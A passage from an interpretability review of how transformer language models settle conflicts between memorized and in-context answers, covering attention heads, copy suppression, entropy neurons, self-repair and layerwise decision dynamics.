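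Jiao and colleagues found two groups of heads behind these errors. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early to middle layers, attend heavily to examples in certain positions, and their output changes sharply when one of those examples is bad. "Susceptible heads", in late layers, support the right rule less when the prompt includes the bad example. Removing a few heads of either kind improved performance by up to about 11% (relative), while removing random heads made it slightly worse. The gains were often much smaller, and in Qwen3-4B they never exceeded 2%.

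Jiao and colleagues selected susceptible heads because their support shifts from one rule toward the other. Each can therefore support either answer, much like the second head in Li and colleagues' small model, so they aren't a separate group for the wrong answer. Half of the top 20 susceptible heads in Qwen3-4B were the same for arithmetic and for a task with invented words, which suggests that their role is fairly general. Removing the vulnerability heads made some of the top susceptible heads shift less, so the vulnerability heads seem to feed into the susceptible ones.

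Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 models on a different conflict within the prompt. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words and gives examples. The model can either combine the definitions correctly or copy an ending from the most similar example. Six models strongly preferred the copied answer and eight the correct one. Model size did not determine the preference, since Pythia-12B copied and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the definitions.

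Yang and colleagues then silenced the five heads that most strongly promoted copying. This shifted the balance in several models but did not remove the preference for the copied answer. Blocking the model's attention to the misleading ending had a much larger effect, so most of that ending's influence must travel through other heads. They also trained a small model with a penalty that reduced ten copying heads' attention to the misleading ending almost to zero, but that ending still controlled the answer more than the word in the question did. Identifying which part of the prompt a competing answer comes from can therefore be much easier than identifying the heads responsible for it.

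Overlap should be greatest when both answers come from memory, since the model has to retrieve the same kind of fact about the same person. Pham and colleagues tested this with the models they had trained on contradictory biographies. For each version of a fact, they took the 30 heads that contributed most to it and discarded those that contributed strongly to both versions. On average, 7 to 14 of the 30 heads remained for invented people, depending on the model, and 5 to 11 for real-world facts, so most of the important heads contributed to both answers.

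The few specialized heads could still strongly affect which answer the model gave. In OPT-2.7B, removing all 30 top heads for the version that the model preferred made it switch to the other version in 48% of cases. Removing only the specialized ones made it switch in 99%, probably because the shared heads also supported the other version, so removing them weakened both. For real-world facts, however, both kinds of removal made the model switch in about 51% of cases. When Pham and colleagues applied Li and colleagues' two-run method to the specialized heads, it switched at least 97% of answers about invented people in all four models, but only 56% to 87% of answers about real-world facts.

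Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that handle conflicts in general by selecting those that ranked near the top in at least half of the cases. Patching these heads changed at most about half of the answers about invented people and 29% of those about real-world facts. They conclude that a dedicated conflict circuit is unlikely, though a finer search might still find one.

### Models with more than 8 billion parameters

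Most of these models are small. Jiao and colleagues studied models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Pham and colleagues up to 4 billion. The largest models tested by removing heads on prompts where memory and context conflict still seem to be the 12- and 13-billion-parameter models that Jin and colleagues pruned in 2024, and both are far behind current models.

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that about 5% of heads copied information from long prompts in every model tested, including larger ones such as Qwen1.5-14B and Mixtral 8×7B. Some of these heads were active in nearly any context, and others only in certain ones. This suggests that a small group of copying heads is common in models of that size, but it does not show whether those heads also recall facts.

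Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that the memory answer and the context answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network, which fits the three-stage account. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reports that patterns in how Llama-3.1-8B represents conflicting passages also appeared in GPT-OSS-20B. Neither study removed heads, and many arrangements of heads could produce the same results.

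Heads can be ablated even in large models. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) describes the removal of 130 repetition-sensitive heads from Llama-3.1-70B. Without them, the model completed patterns less accurately, but a classifier could still identify the pattern every time from the outputs of other heads. A model can evidently lose the ability to use information while still representing it, so a wrong answer after ablation doesn't prove that the model no longer represents the competing answer.

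Larger models may even give cleaner results. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) reports removing attention heads that seemed to direct coding agents to the right place in a program. In a 32-billion-parameter model, removing ten such heads lowered the chance of the correct first action by 17 percentage points more than removing random heads did, and the agent could still use its tools. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, every set of heads that mattered for finding the right place was also necessary for using any tool, which made it impossible to tell a specific effect from general damage.

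### How separate do the competitors have to be?

Overlap between memory heads and context heads fits a theory taken from the visual cortex, where objects compete because they share neurons. A head that can write either "Paris" or "Rome" resembles the shared neuron in the circuit by Reynolds and colleagues. Its inputs, the vectors at "France" and at "Rome", are at different token positions, so an experimenter can block one without changing the other.

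Mutual inhibition requires more, because there has to be an x1 that lowers x2. But x1 and x2 are amounts of support, and each can be spread over many heads. Suppose head A adds 3 to Rome and 1 to Paris, while head B adds 1 to Rome and 3 to Paris. If we add an extra 30% of A's output and remove 10% of B's, Rome gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and Paris gains 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so we can change the support for one answer alone using only mixed heads. This is impossible only if all the heads favor the two answers in the same proportion, and none of the studies found that.

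Heads that support the memorized answer in some prompts and the contextual answer in others are a more serious problem than heads that contribute to both. In Lee and Maunsell's equation, attention changes the weight of a stimulus (N), but the neuron's own preference for it (D) stays the same. If a head's preferences instead changed with every prompt, the heads supporting each answer would differ from prompt to prompt, and measurements from one set of prompts would predict little about another.

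The reversals that Li and colleagues found could come from a change in either N or D. Head 3 in layer 9 may attend to different words when the prompt contains a paragraph, but still write the same thing when it attends to a given word. That would be a change in N, which the brain models allow. Or the word's vector may have changed by the time the head reads it, so the head writes something different with the same attention. That would be a change in D. Removing the whole head doesn't distinguish between the two. An experimenter could separate them by recording the head's attention to each word, and what it writes per unit of attention, on both kinds of prompt.

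## Does the winning answer suppress the losing one?

Researchers have found several components in language models that lower the logits of particular tokens. Most of the suppression they have traced so far acts on the leading token, so it is a leak rather than mutual inhibition between the answers.

### Copy suppression

L10H7 is one of the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the context answer's logit in conflict prompts. McDougall and colleagues named its main function *copy suppression* and described it in three steps. Given the text "All's fair in love and":

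1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next token is "love", which is already in the text.
2. Because of this prediction, L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more probable.

They checked the last two steps by examining the head's weights. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended to that token alone. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten, out of about 50,000, whose logits would fall the most. They also calculated how strongly a prediction of each token would draw the head's attention to each possible earlier token. For 95.7% of tokens, the prediction would draw the most attention to the same token. They then ran GPT-2 on ordinary web text with a version of L10H7 that could do little besides copy suppression. This version reproduced 76.9%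 of the head's effect on the output probabilities.

In the example, suppressing "love" helps "war" win, but the head suppresses "love" because the model is already predicting it, not because "war" has support. McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces such heads. They may keep the model from becoming overconfident, since L10H7 reduces overconfidence while most other heads increase it.

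Copy suppression requires an earlier occurrence of the predicted token. The France prompt contains "Rome" but not "Paris", so the head can lower "Rome" but has nothing to attend to for "Paris", however strongly the model predicts it. "Paris" might still fall slightly, because a head that attends to "Rome" also lowers other tokens, which may include similar words.

Two other models also suppress their leading answer. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and found that its late MLPs tended to lower the logit of the most likely next token. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has late *features* (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts) that become active just before a word such as "Austin" and lower that word's logit.

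### Neurons that restrain copying

*Entropy neurons* are MLP neurons that write mostly in directions the output matrix maps to almost zero. They hardly affect the ranking of tokens, but they can make the residual stream vector longer. This increases the divisor in the final rescaling step and spreads the probabilities more evenly, which raises their entropy.

Earlier research suggested that induction heads influence entropy neurons, so *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these neurons restrain copying. The researchers recorded each model's answers to prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", then added a false statement, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They then replaced the activity of the entropy neurons in the last layer with its average over the dataset. In Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model, this affected only 12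 neurons. For comparison, they did the same to 100 random sets of 12 other neurons.

The table shows how often Phi-1.5 switched its answer, with the average for the random sets in parentheses.

| Original answer | Switched to context answer | Switched to memory answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5% (0.3%) | 1.1% (0.2%) |
| Memory | 0.4% (0.2%) | – |
| Context | – | 0.3% (0.1%) |

Tighidet and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. Their clearest evidence comes from cases where the model had originally given neither the memorized answer nor the context answer. Removing the neurons switched 2.5% of these to the context answer in Phi-1.5, 2% in Pythia-1.4B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 6.2% in Llama-3-8B. But in Phi-1.5 it switched only 0.4% of memorized answers to the context answer, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were removed. The neurons therefore have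 very little influence on whether the model chooses the memorized answer or the context answer.

The entropy neurons may not act against copying in particular, either. Removing them turned "neither" answers into memory answers at over five times the rate that removing random sets of neurons did, so they seem to suppress both kinds of answer. The effect is less distinctive in some models. In Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B, removing about one random set in twelve changed at least as many answers as removing the entropy neurons did.

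The position of these neurons helps explain why the effects are small. In Llama-3-8B, only the final rescaling and the output matrix come after them, and rescaling can't change which token has the highest logit. The neurons can therefore change the top token only through their direct effects on individual logits. These effects are small, so they can't change it unless the top logits are already close.

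### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a better example of one option inhibiting another. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find a sports figure with that name, but it answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan.

Researchers traced the difference to a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Michael Jordan's name activates other features, which respond to familiar people and to questions with known answers, and these reduce the activity of the "can't answer" features. An unfamiliar name leaves the "can't answer" features active, so the assistant refuses to answer.

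Interventions support this account. When researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport, seemingly at random. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, the model's response sometimes suggested uncertainty. However, the researchers often had to push the features well beyond their natural levels, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. The circuit they found is probably only part of the mechanism.

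This is inhibition of the kind the accumulator model requires, since activity for one option lowers activity for another. But one of the options is the refusal "I apologize", and the inhibition comes from a separate signal that the name is familiar, not from the competing answer "Basketball". When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The features for familiar names were active and had inhibited the refusal, even though the model had no correct answer to give. When researchers weakened these features enough, the model refused.

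Other models also show the reverse kind of inhibition. Directions in their internal vectors that mark a name as unfamiliar reduce the attention of the heads that extract facts about it. In a conflict prompt, a signal from the context might similarly switch off Paris as the default answer, but neither set of experiments tested this.

### Choosing an answer by addition

A model can also pick the right answer without inhibition. *Summing Up the Facts* calls a computation additive if it meets three conditions:

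- Several components each raise the correct answer's logit independently.
- Their effects on the rest of the vocabulary differ.
- Together they favor the correct answer, even if some of them individually favor another.

The paper illustrates this with deciding whether a number is divisible by six. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, and another independently adds 1 if it is divisible by three. The answer is yes if the total exceeds 1.5, so 12 passes with a total of 2, while 8 fails with a total of 1.

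Factual recall in Pythia-2.8B uses some attention heads that read only the subject, some that read only the relation, and some that read both. The MLPs at the last position also promote every answer of the right type. The subject-only heads read the subject whatever the question is, so one of them still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The model doesn't fully remove these irrelevant answers, and many of them remain among its highest-ranked tokens.

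Lowering the logit of an answer that is already far behind would barely improve a model's next-token predictions. Softmax magnifies differences between logits, so an answer whose logit is 5 below the leader's is less than 1% as probable. These prompts contain no false statement, however, so the results show only that a model can select an answer without suppressing the others. They don't show that it does so when the prompt contradicts its memory.

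Two papers that do study conflicts disagree about whether the context suppresses the correct answer. *CoRect* (2026) applied the logit lens to 500 conflict cases based on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into Google. The correct answer was often present in the middle layers, but other answers overtook it later. *CoRect* calls this "parametric suppression". But it tracked the answer's rank, which falls whenever other tokens' logits rise past the answer's, even if nothing lowers the answer's own logit.

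*Simulated Adoption* (2026) argues that the suppression is a side effect of promoting the rival, caused by the final rescaling. Suppose the context adds a vector that points toward Rome, at right angles both to the existing vector and to the direction for Paris. For Paris, the result is

new logit = old logit / √(1 + r²)

Here r is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the existing one. If r is 0.5, a logit of 13 for Paris falls to about 11.6. The logits of all other answers that the added vector doesn't promote shrink by the same 11%, so a fall in the Paris logit alone would need a different explanation.

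The right angles are an idealization, since Rome and Paris are similar words and a vector that promotes one may also promote the other. The paper also assumes that the rescaling would make it ineffective to subtract the correct token's vector directly. That assumption is hard to reconcile with L10H7, which lowers logits in much the same way in a model with a similar rescaling step.

### Comparing the same token where it wins and where it loses

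In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) looked directly for components that push a losing token down. The test uses pairs of positions in ordinary text where the last four tokens are the same but the model confidently predicts different next tokens. For example, after "went back to the", the model might predict "boat" in a story about fishing and "car" in a story about a robbery, because attention carried over information from earlier in each story.

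Oskin collected 100 such pairs for each of six models. Three were public models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and Oskin had trained the other three. For each losing token, such as "boat" in the robbery story, Oskin calculated how much each MLP neuron and each attention head channel raised or lowered the token's logit relative to the vocabulary average. A channel is one of the numbers in a head's output before the head writes to the residual stream, and each head in GPT-2 small has 64.

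The contributions to the losing token added up to a positive number in at least 95% of pairs. The winner simply received more, with a median lead of three to five logits, making it about 20 to 150 times as probable. Across the six models, the losing token typically got 63% to 84% as much net support as the winner.

In the earlier accumulator example, with inputs of 1.2 and 1.0, option 2 ended with 83% of option 1's activity when there was no inhibition, 57% with weak inhibition and zero with strong inhibition. The comparison is rough because the real inputs are unknown, but it is strong evidence against a winner-take-all process in these models. Weak inhibition remains possible.

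Positive net support doesn't rule out a suppressing circuit, because the contributions in each direction are much larger than the net. In a typical model, the contributions against the predicted token are about seven times the net result, so a net score of 10 would come from 80 in favor and 70 against. Oskin therefore compared the contributions against the losing token with those against two control tokens, one a competitor from the model's top fifty predictions and the other a random token from the vocabulary.

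The table shows results for the three public models and one that Oskin trained with the GPT-2 small architecture. The first three columns of numbers give the contributions against each token as a fraction of those in its favor. The last two show how much the token's logit rose when Oskin removed the eight components that lowered it most.

| Model | Losing token | Competitor | Random token | Rise, losing token | Rise, competitor |
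|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Oskin's model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The model pushes the losing token down about as much as it pushes down a competitor that was never close to winning. The opposing contributions are also no more concentrated in a few components than chance would produce. In GPT-2 small, 90% of them come from 24% of the components, compared with 23% after Oskin randomly shuffled the contributions' signs. Oskin also did not find individual components that started opposing a token specifically where it lost.

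Removing components led to the same conclusion. When Oskin removed the eight components that most promoted the winning token, the prediction changed in 30% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing the eight that most opposed the losing token made that token win in only 8% to 26% of pairs, and Oskin reports that any token would have benefited about as much. Oskin attributes most of the canceling contributions to the model moving and reorganizing information between layers.

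### Suppression that this comparison could miss

Oskin's method counts only what each component writes directly to a token's logit. If the signal for "car" reduced the activity of the components that promote "boat", the method would find no negative contribution, only less support for "boat". The 16 components that most promoted a token when it won did contribute less when it lost, only 48% to 73% as much.

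This drop could be due to inhibition or lost support. The robbery story presumably contains less about boats than the fishing story, so the components that promote "boat" have less to respond to. The four shared tokens keep the end of the text constant, but not the evidence for each answer. An experiment must hold that evidence fixed to distinguish the two explanations.

Counting channels separately could also miss a suppressing head. If L10H7's effect is spread over many of its 64 channels, removing the eight strongest opposing components would remove only part of it. Oskin notes that treating each head as one component more than halves the number of components needed to explain a prediction, but also found that attention channels supplied no more of the opposition than their number would suggest. There is therefore no sign that many such heads act on losing tokens.

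Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so lowering every token except "car" by 2 would have the same effect as raising "car" by 2. The claim that one answer inhibits another is therefore meaningful only if the inhibition lowers some tokens more than others. Oskin's random tokens provide a check on this, and the losing tokens faced relatively less opposition than the random ones.

### Self-repair

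Most of the evidence on both sides relies partly on removing components, but the remaining components often compensate for the removed ones, an effect called *self-repair*. In Oskin's version of GPT-2 small, removing the components that contributed most to a token's logit lowered that logit by only 42% to 50% of their contribution, because the remaining components compensated for the rest.

McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In one example, they replaced the output of the attention in layer 18 of the Chinchilla model with its output on other prompts, and the attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't have taught it to compensate in this way.

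Self-repair has at least three causes:

- Rescaling enlarges the contributions that remain. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the recovery.
- Some components cancel part of what earlier ones wrote. If a head adds 1 to Rome and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so Rome falls by only 0.3.
- Backup heads attend less to a word when earlier heads have already copied it. Without those earlier heads, the backup heads copy the word themselves.

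Copy suppression belongs to the second group. McDougall and colleagues removed the heads that copy the right name in sentences about Mary and John, and measured how much later components compensated. The copy suppression heads L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the recovery, because they had less of a prediction to suppress. Copy suppression therefore makes a model more resistant to damage.

Self-repair can hide inhibition when an experimenter removes either support for Rome or a suppressing head. Without the suppressing head L10H7, for example, the copied token is still strongly predicted at the next layer, so L11H10 suppresses it more.

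Oskin's figure of 8% to 26% could therefore understate the opposing components' effect. It is also hard to compare with the 30% to 72% for the winner's promoters, because the model may recover more from one kind of removal than from the other. The comparison between losing tokens and control tokens is more reliable because it uses the same kind of removal for both.

Some self-repair may also be an artifact of the experiment. A model with missing parts can enter states that no real prompt would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that its behavior in those states may reveal little about how it normally works. They recommend holding the rescaling factor fixed, or using path patching instead of removing whole components.

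### How both sides could be right

Copy suppression is consistent with Oskin's results, even though GPT-2 small is one of the models in Oskin's comparison. L10H7 suppresses tokens that are already in the text and that the model is about to predict. In ordinary text, many losing tokens meet neither condition. Even when L10H7 suppresses a token that ends up losing, as with "love", it responds to that token's lead, not to the strength of the winner.

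The results also come from different situations. In Oskin's pairs, nothing in the text contradicts what the model learned, and the right answer depends on the context as usual. Suppressing "boat" would be of little use in a story that hardly supports it, but suppression would be more useful in a conflict prompt, where both answers have strong support. Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that training can produce inhibition between two kinds of response, at least when one is a default that the model often has to override.

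Current evidence suggests that these models fit independent accumulation with a leak on the leading token better than mutual inhibition. The winning answer usually gets more support while the losing one keeps most of its own, and the suppression that researchers have traced to specific attention heads mostly narrows the winner's lead. The evidence is weaker for conflict prompts because nobody has applied controls like Oskin's to them.

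### An experiment that would decide it

The logit test for inhibition compares a conflict prompt with a matched prompt that has no rival answer. Adding the rival's support to the matched prompt, instead of removing it from the conflict prompt, would avoid most of the problems with ablation:

1. Run "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" and save what the copying heads write at the last position.
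2. Run "The capital of France is lovely. What is the capital of France?" and add the saved output at the same layers, first at 25% strength, then at 50%, 75% and 100%. Hold the rescaling factors fixed.
3. At each strength, measure how much the later components contribute to the centered logits of Paris, of Madrid and of an unrelated word such as "table".

The second prompt contains support for Rome but not the word "Rome", so no head can divide its attention between "France" and "Rome", and copy suppression has no earlier "Rome" to attend to. The evidence for Paris also stays the same, as the preferred pattern did in Ray and colleagues' recordings from visual neurons. Measuring only the later components excludes any direct effect the added vector has on Paris through the similarity of the two words.

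Three results would be informative:

| Paris | Madrid | "table" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | No change | Independent accumulation |
| Falls | No change | No change | Rome inhibits the memory answer |
| Falls | Falls | No change | Rome inhibits plausible rivals in general |

The size of any fall also matters. If Paris lost 0.05 for every 1 added to Rome, adding 10 to Rome would lower Paris by only 0.5. This inhibition would explain little of a lead of three to five logits. At a rate of 0.3, Paris would fall by 3, which is enough to decide many conflicts.

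*Mutual* inhibition also requires the memorized answer to suppress the contextual one. An experimenter could test this with a prompt that gives Rome as the capital of an invented country, for which the model has no memorized answer. Adding the output of the heads that extract "Paris" from "France" should then lower Rome. If Rome lowers Paris but Paris doesn't lower Rome, the inhibition isn't mutual, and context can switch off memory much as a familiar name switches off a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

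## Does the computation settle on an answer as a neural decision does?

The leaky competing accumulator predicts how a decision develops as well as how it ends. If we treat layers as time, we can test three predictions about how the decision develops. A strong wrong answer may lead for a while before the right one overtakes it. Decisions between closely matched answers should take longer. And the state should settle and then resist small disturbances.

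### Chicago first, then Springfield

Many people who are asked for the capital of Illinois think of Chicago before they remember Springfield. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for the same pattern in 18 language models with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters. They compared questions like this one, which have a tempting wrong answer, with similar questions that don't, such as one asking for the capital of France, with Marseilles as the wrong answer.

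| Task | Example with a tempting wrong answer | Right | Tempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | "The capital of Illinois is" | Springfield | Chicago |
| Recognizing capitals | The same, after a sentence naming both cities | Springfield | Chicago |
| Classifying animals | "A whale is a type of" | mammal | fish |
| Gender bias | "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother. The carpenter is a" | woman | man |
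| Syllogisms | A valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion | valid | invalid |

At each layer, they used the logit lens to calculate

log-odds = log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

This equals the margin between the two logits, because the softmax divisor cancels out. They then summarized each question with two numbers. *Change of mind* is how far the model moved back after leaning toward the wrong answer:

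change of mind = min(0, final log-odds) − lowest log-odds

It is zero if the log-odds never fell below zero. *Time to decision* is the first layer from which the log-odds stays at or above zero. (The printed formula must be a mistake, because it takes the last such layer, which would always be the final one.) If the model ends up preferring the wrong answer, its time to decision is the number of layers.

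The table applies both measures to invented log-odds from a model with six layers.

| Course | Log-odds, layers 1 to 6 | Change of mind | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | −0.5, −2.0, −1.0, 0.5, 2.0, 3.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Right throughout | 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.5, 3.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong throughout | −0.5, −2.0, −2.5, −2.0, −1.5, −1.0 | 1.5 | 6 |

As the last row shows, a model can get a positive change of mind without ever preferring the right answer.

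Both measures were generally higher when the wrong answer was tempting. When recalling capitals, OLMo-2 13B favored the tempting wrong city in its middle layers and the capital in later ones. GPT-2 favored the tempting city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B favored the capital throughout. When the wrong city was not tempting, all three models favored the capital at every layer.

Mid-sized models switched answers most often, whether or not the wrong answer was tempting. The largest models settled on an answer earliest, and tempting wrong answers delayed them less. Their higher accuracy could explain part of this trend, because a wrong final answer counts as the latest possible decision.

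Tempting answers did not increase change of mind in the gender bias and syllogism tasks. These tasks most resemble a memory-context conflict, since the text supports one answer while associations or beliefs from training support another. Tempting answers still increased time to decision, which can happen if the log-odds stays just below zero until a late layer. The clearest early swings toward a rival answer therefore came from questions about capitals and animals, where the prompt did not contradict the model's training.

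### What an early lead implies about inhibition

Subtracting one accumulator equation from the other gives the rate at which the margin changes:

d(x1 − x2)/dt = (I1 − I2) + (w − k) × (x1 − x2)

If both activities start at zero and the inputs are constant, the option with the stronger input leads from the start. A change of mind therefore requires the option with the weaker input to start with higher activity, or the inputs to arrive at different times. Different arrival times are plausible in a transformer. For example, early layers might associate Illinois with Chicago before later layers retrieve the state's capital.

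Suppose Chicago has an input of 1.0 from the start, Springfield has an input of 1.2 that begins after 3 units of time, and k is 0.2 as before. Without inhibition, Springfield overtakes Chicago at about time 8.9. With w = 0.4, Chicago's early activity suppresses Springfield so that it never overtakes, and the system settles with Chicago at 5 and Springfield at zero. Strong inhibition thus protects an early leader, so the reversal in OLMo-2 13B fits independent accumulation at least as well as it fits mutual inhibition.

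Hu and colleagues also looked at how each layer changed the two logits and found none that worked mainly by lowering one of them. A layer could still contain a suppressing head if other components in the layer outweigh it, but the result agrees with Oskin's finding that losing tokens mostly lose because they get less support.

### Do the same questions slow people down?

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the course of a model's computation could predict human behavior. They had 56 people type the capitals while software logged every keystroke, and they had 41 people choose between two cities. They also used existing data, including the mouse movements of 108 people who clicked on an animal's category. In such experiments, people who feel drawn to "fish" often move the mouse toward it before clicking on "mammal".

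For each model, the researchers first predicted people's accuracy, response times and other behavior from the model's final layer alone. Adding one measure of how the model's own prediction had developed across layers, such as change of mind or time to decision, improved many of these predictions. The results were similar for two vision transformers and people recognizing distorted images. Those images had no particular tempting answer, so the researchers used measures of confidence and uncertainty.

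Larger models tended to be better predictors for syllogisms and recognizing capitals, but worse for classifying animals. Many combinations of model, measure and behavior had almost no predictive power.

The successful predictions suggest that similar questions are difficult for people and models, and that the final layer doesn't capture all of this difficulty. They can't show that the answers inhibit each other, because accumulators without inhibition also fit human response times well.

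### Do close contests take longer?

Time to decision is an imperfect test of this prediction. An accumulator takes longer to decide a close contest because the margin needs more time to reach a threshold. But if both inputs start together, the margin has the right sign immediately, however close the contest is. So the layer at which the margin reaches a threshold above zero, such as 3, would be a better measure than the layer at which it passes zero.

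Multiple-choice questions provide some evidence against longer contests. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters 100 questions from each of four datasets. They used the logit lens to rank the answer letters at each layer, then found the layer where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improved most.

In Qwen3-4B, this was layer 25 of 36 for all four datasets, even though the model got 86% of the commonsense questions right and only 41% of the graduate-level ones. At that layer, the eventual answer's average rank was between 1.01 and 1.09 in every dataset, where 1 would mean that it always came first, so few of the harder questions can have remained undecided after it.

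Llama-3.1-8B fits the prediction better. Its biggest improvement came at layer 18 for three datasets but at layer 23 for the graduate-level questions. At layer 18, the eventual answer had an average rank of 1.42 on QASC, where the model got 74% right, and 1.97 on MMLU-Pro, where it got 59% right. The model had apparently settled on an answer for fewer of the harder questions by that layer. After fine-tuning, however, the biggest improvement on the graduate-level questions also came at layer 18.

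These are averages over whole datasets, so they could hide a minority of close contests that ended late. The fixed layer may also be where the model converts an answer it has already chosen into a letter. That would explain why accuracy was close to chance just before that layer in most cases, and why the layer hardly depended on the questions.

Two studies of conflicting memories also point to the last part of the network. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines models that have memorized both an older and a newer answer to a question. Its patching experiment replaced the vector at one token, one layer at a time, and measured how often the answer flipped. This rate hardly varied over the first 60% of the layers and then climbed to a peak. The band of layers close to the peak was 6 layers wide in two Qwen models and 14 in a Mistral model. The experiment shows where the vector begins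 to determine the answer, but it doesn't compare cases where the two answers are closely matched with cases where one is much stronger.

Pham and colleagues made such a comparison, using the logit lens to measure uncertainty at each layer of two models, one trained on contradictory biographies and one trained without the contradictions. Uncertainty fell at the same pace in both until the last eight of 48 layers. Pham and colleagues suggest that the model commits to a prediction early and that the conflict affects processing only at the end. If so, the conflicting answers have few layers in which to compete.

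A transformer can't add layers for a difficult question, so a close contest might end with a small margin instead of taking longer. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024), Brothers, Tien and colleagues had GPT-2 XL supply the last word of 330 English idioms. The word it chose typically had a probability of about 0.65 when correct and 0.15 when incorrect. But some prompts gave only one common word of the idiom, which leaves many plausible endings, so a low probability doesn't necessarily mean that two strong answers were competing.

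### Attractors

An *attractor* is a state that a system approaches from a range of starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. The accumulator with strong inhibition has two, one for each answer, at (6, 0) and (0, 5). Neuroscientists have also found attractors in the brain. In some experiments, activity that precedes a movement returns to the same state despite noise.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) looked for similar behavior in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 passages, before every attention and MLP step, and found the two directions in which it varied most. They then took the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." and replaced the vector at a chosen layer with points on a grid in those two directions.

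When they did this at layers 7, 15 and 23, the vector moved back toward its original path. At layer 0 it often ended up far from that path, and at layer 31 it ended up even farther from it, with almost no layers left to correct it. The abstract places the attractor-like behavior in the lower layers, but in this test the recovery was strongest in the middle of the network.

The recovery suggests that later layers can correct a disturbance, as a leak would, but it is weak evidence that the computation settles on an answer. The test used one prompt and followed two directions out of 4,096. Replacing the whole vector with a grid point also erased most of what the original vector had encoded about the prompt. The vectors for different passages follow broadly similar paths in these two directions, so returning to the usual path doesn't imply returning to a particular answer.

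Other measurements from the same study are mixed. A system approaching an attractor slows down, but the residual stream changed by larger amounts in later layers, especially in the last third of the network. Its direction, however, changed less from one layer to the next, so the vector may settle in direction while it keeps growing in length.

To test for competing attractors, one could take a conflict prompt that makes the model answer "Rome" and push a middle layer toward "Paris" with increasing strength. Only strong mutual inhibition predicts a critical strength beyond which the model switches to "Paris" and stays there. But a late push might change the output even without inhibition, because the network ends before the effect fades.

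In a follow-up to their earlier study, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated how a very small change to each layer's input alters its output in three models, and combined the results across layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, changes to the first layer's input ended up almost entirely within about seven directions. In OLMo 3 7B the number was about 42, compared with 326 before training, so the model had learned to discard most differences.

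That is compatible with settling, but the directions that remain could be the ones that distinguish Paris from Rome. Middle layers shrank most disturbances, while late layers amplified more of them, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if the model had already settled. Fernando and Guitchounts calculated all this for single tokens with no others to attend to, so their results leave out the attention that carries an answer from the prompt to the last position.

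### Paths that bend

Researchers often picture attractors as valleys in a landscape, with the state rolling downhill like a ball. One way to draw such a landscape for a transformer is to put the valleys where its vectors are most concentrated. Each layer would then move vectors toward denser regions.

Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, tested this in two small Pythia models. For each of 25,268 tokens in Pythia-160M, Quemy averaged the vectors at every position where that token came next. The average for "dog", for example, included the vector at "the" in "he walked the dog". From layer to layer, the average moved toward greater density for 48% of the tokens, about what chance would produce. The test easily detected the effect in simulated data where Quemy had built it in.

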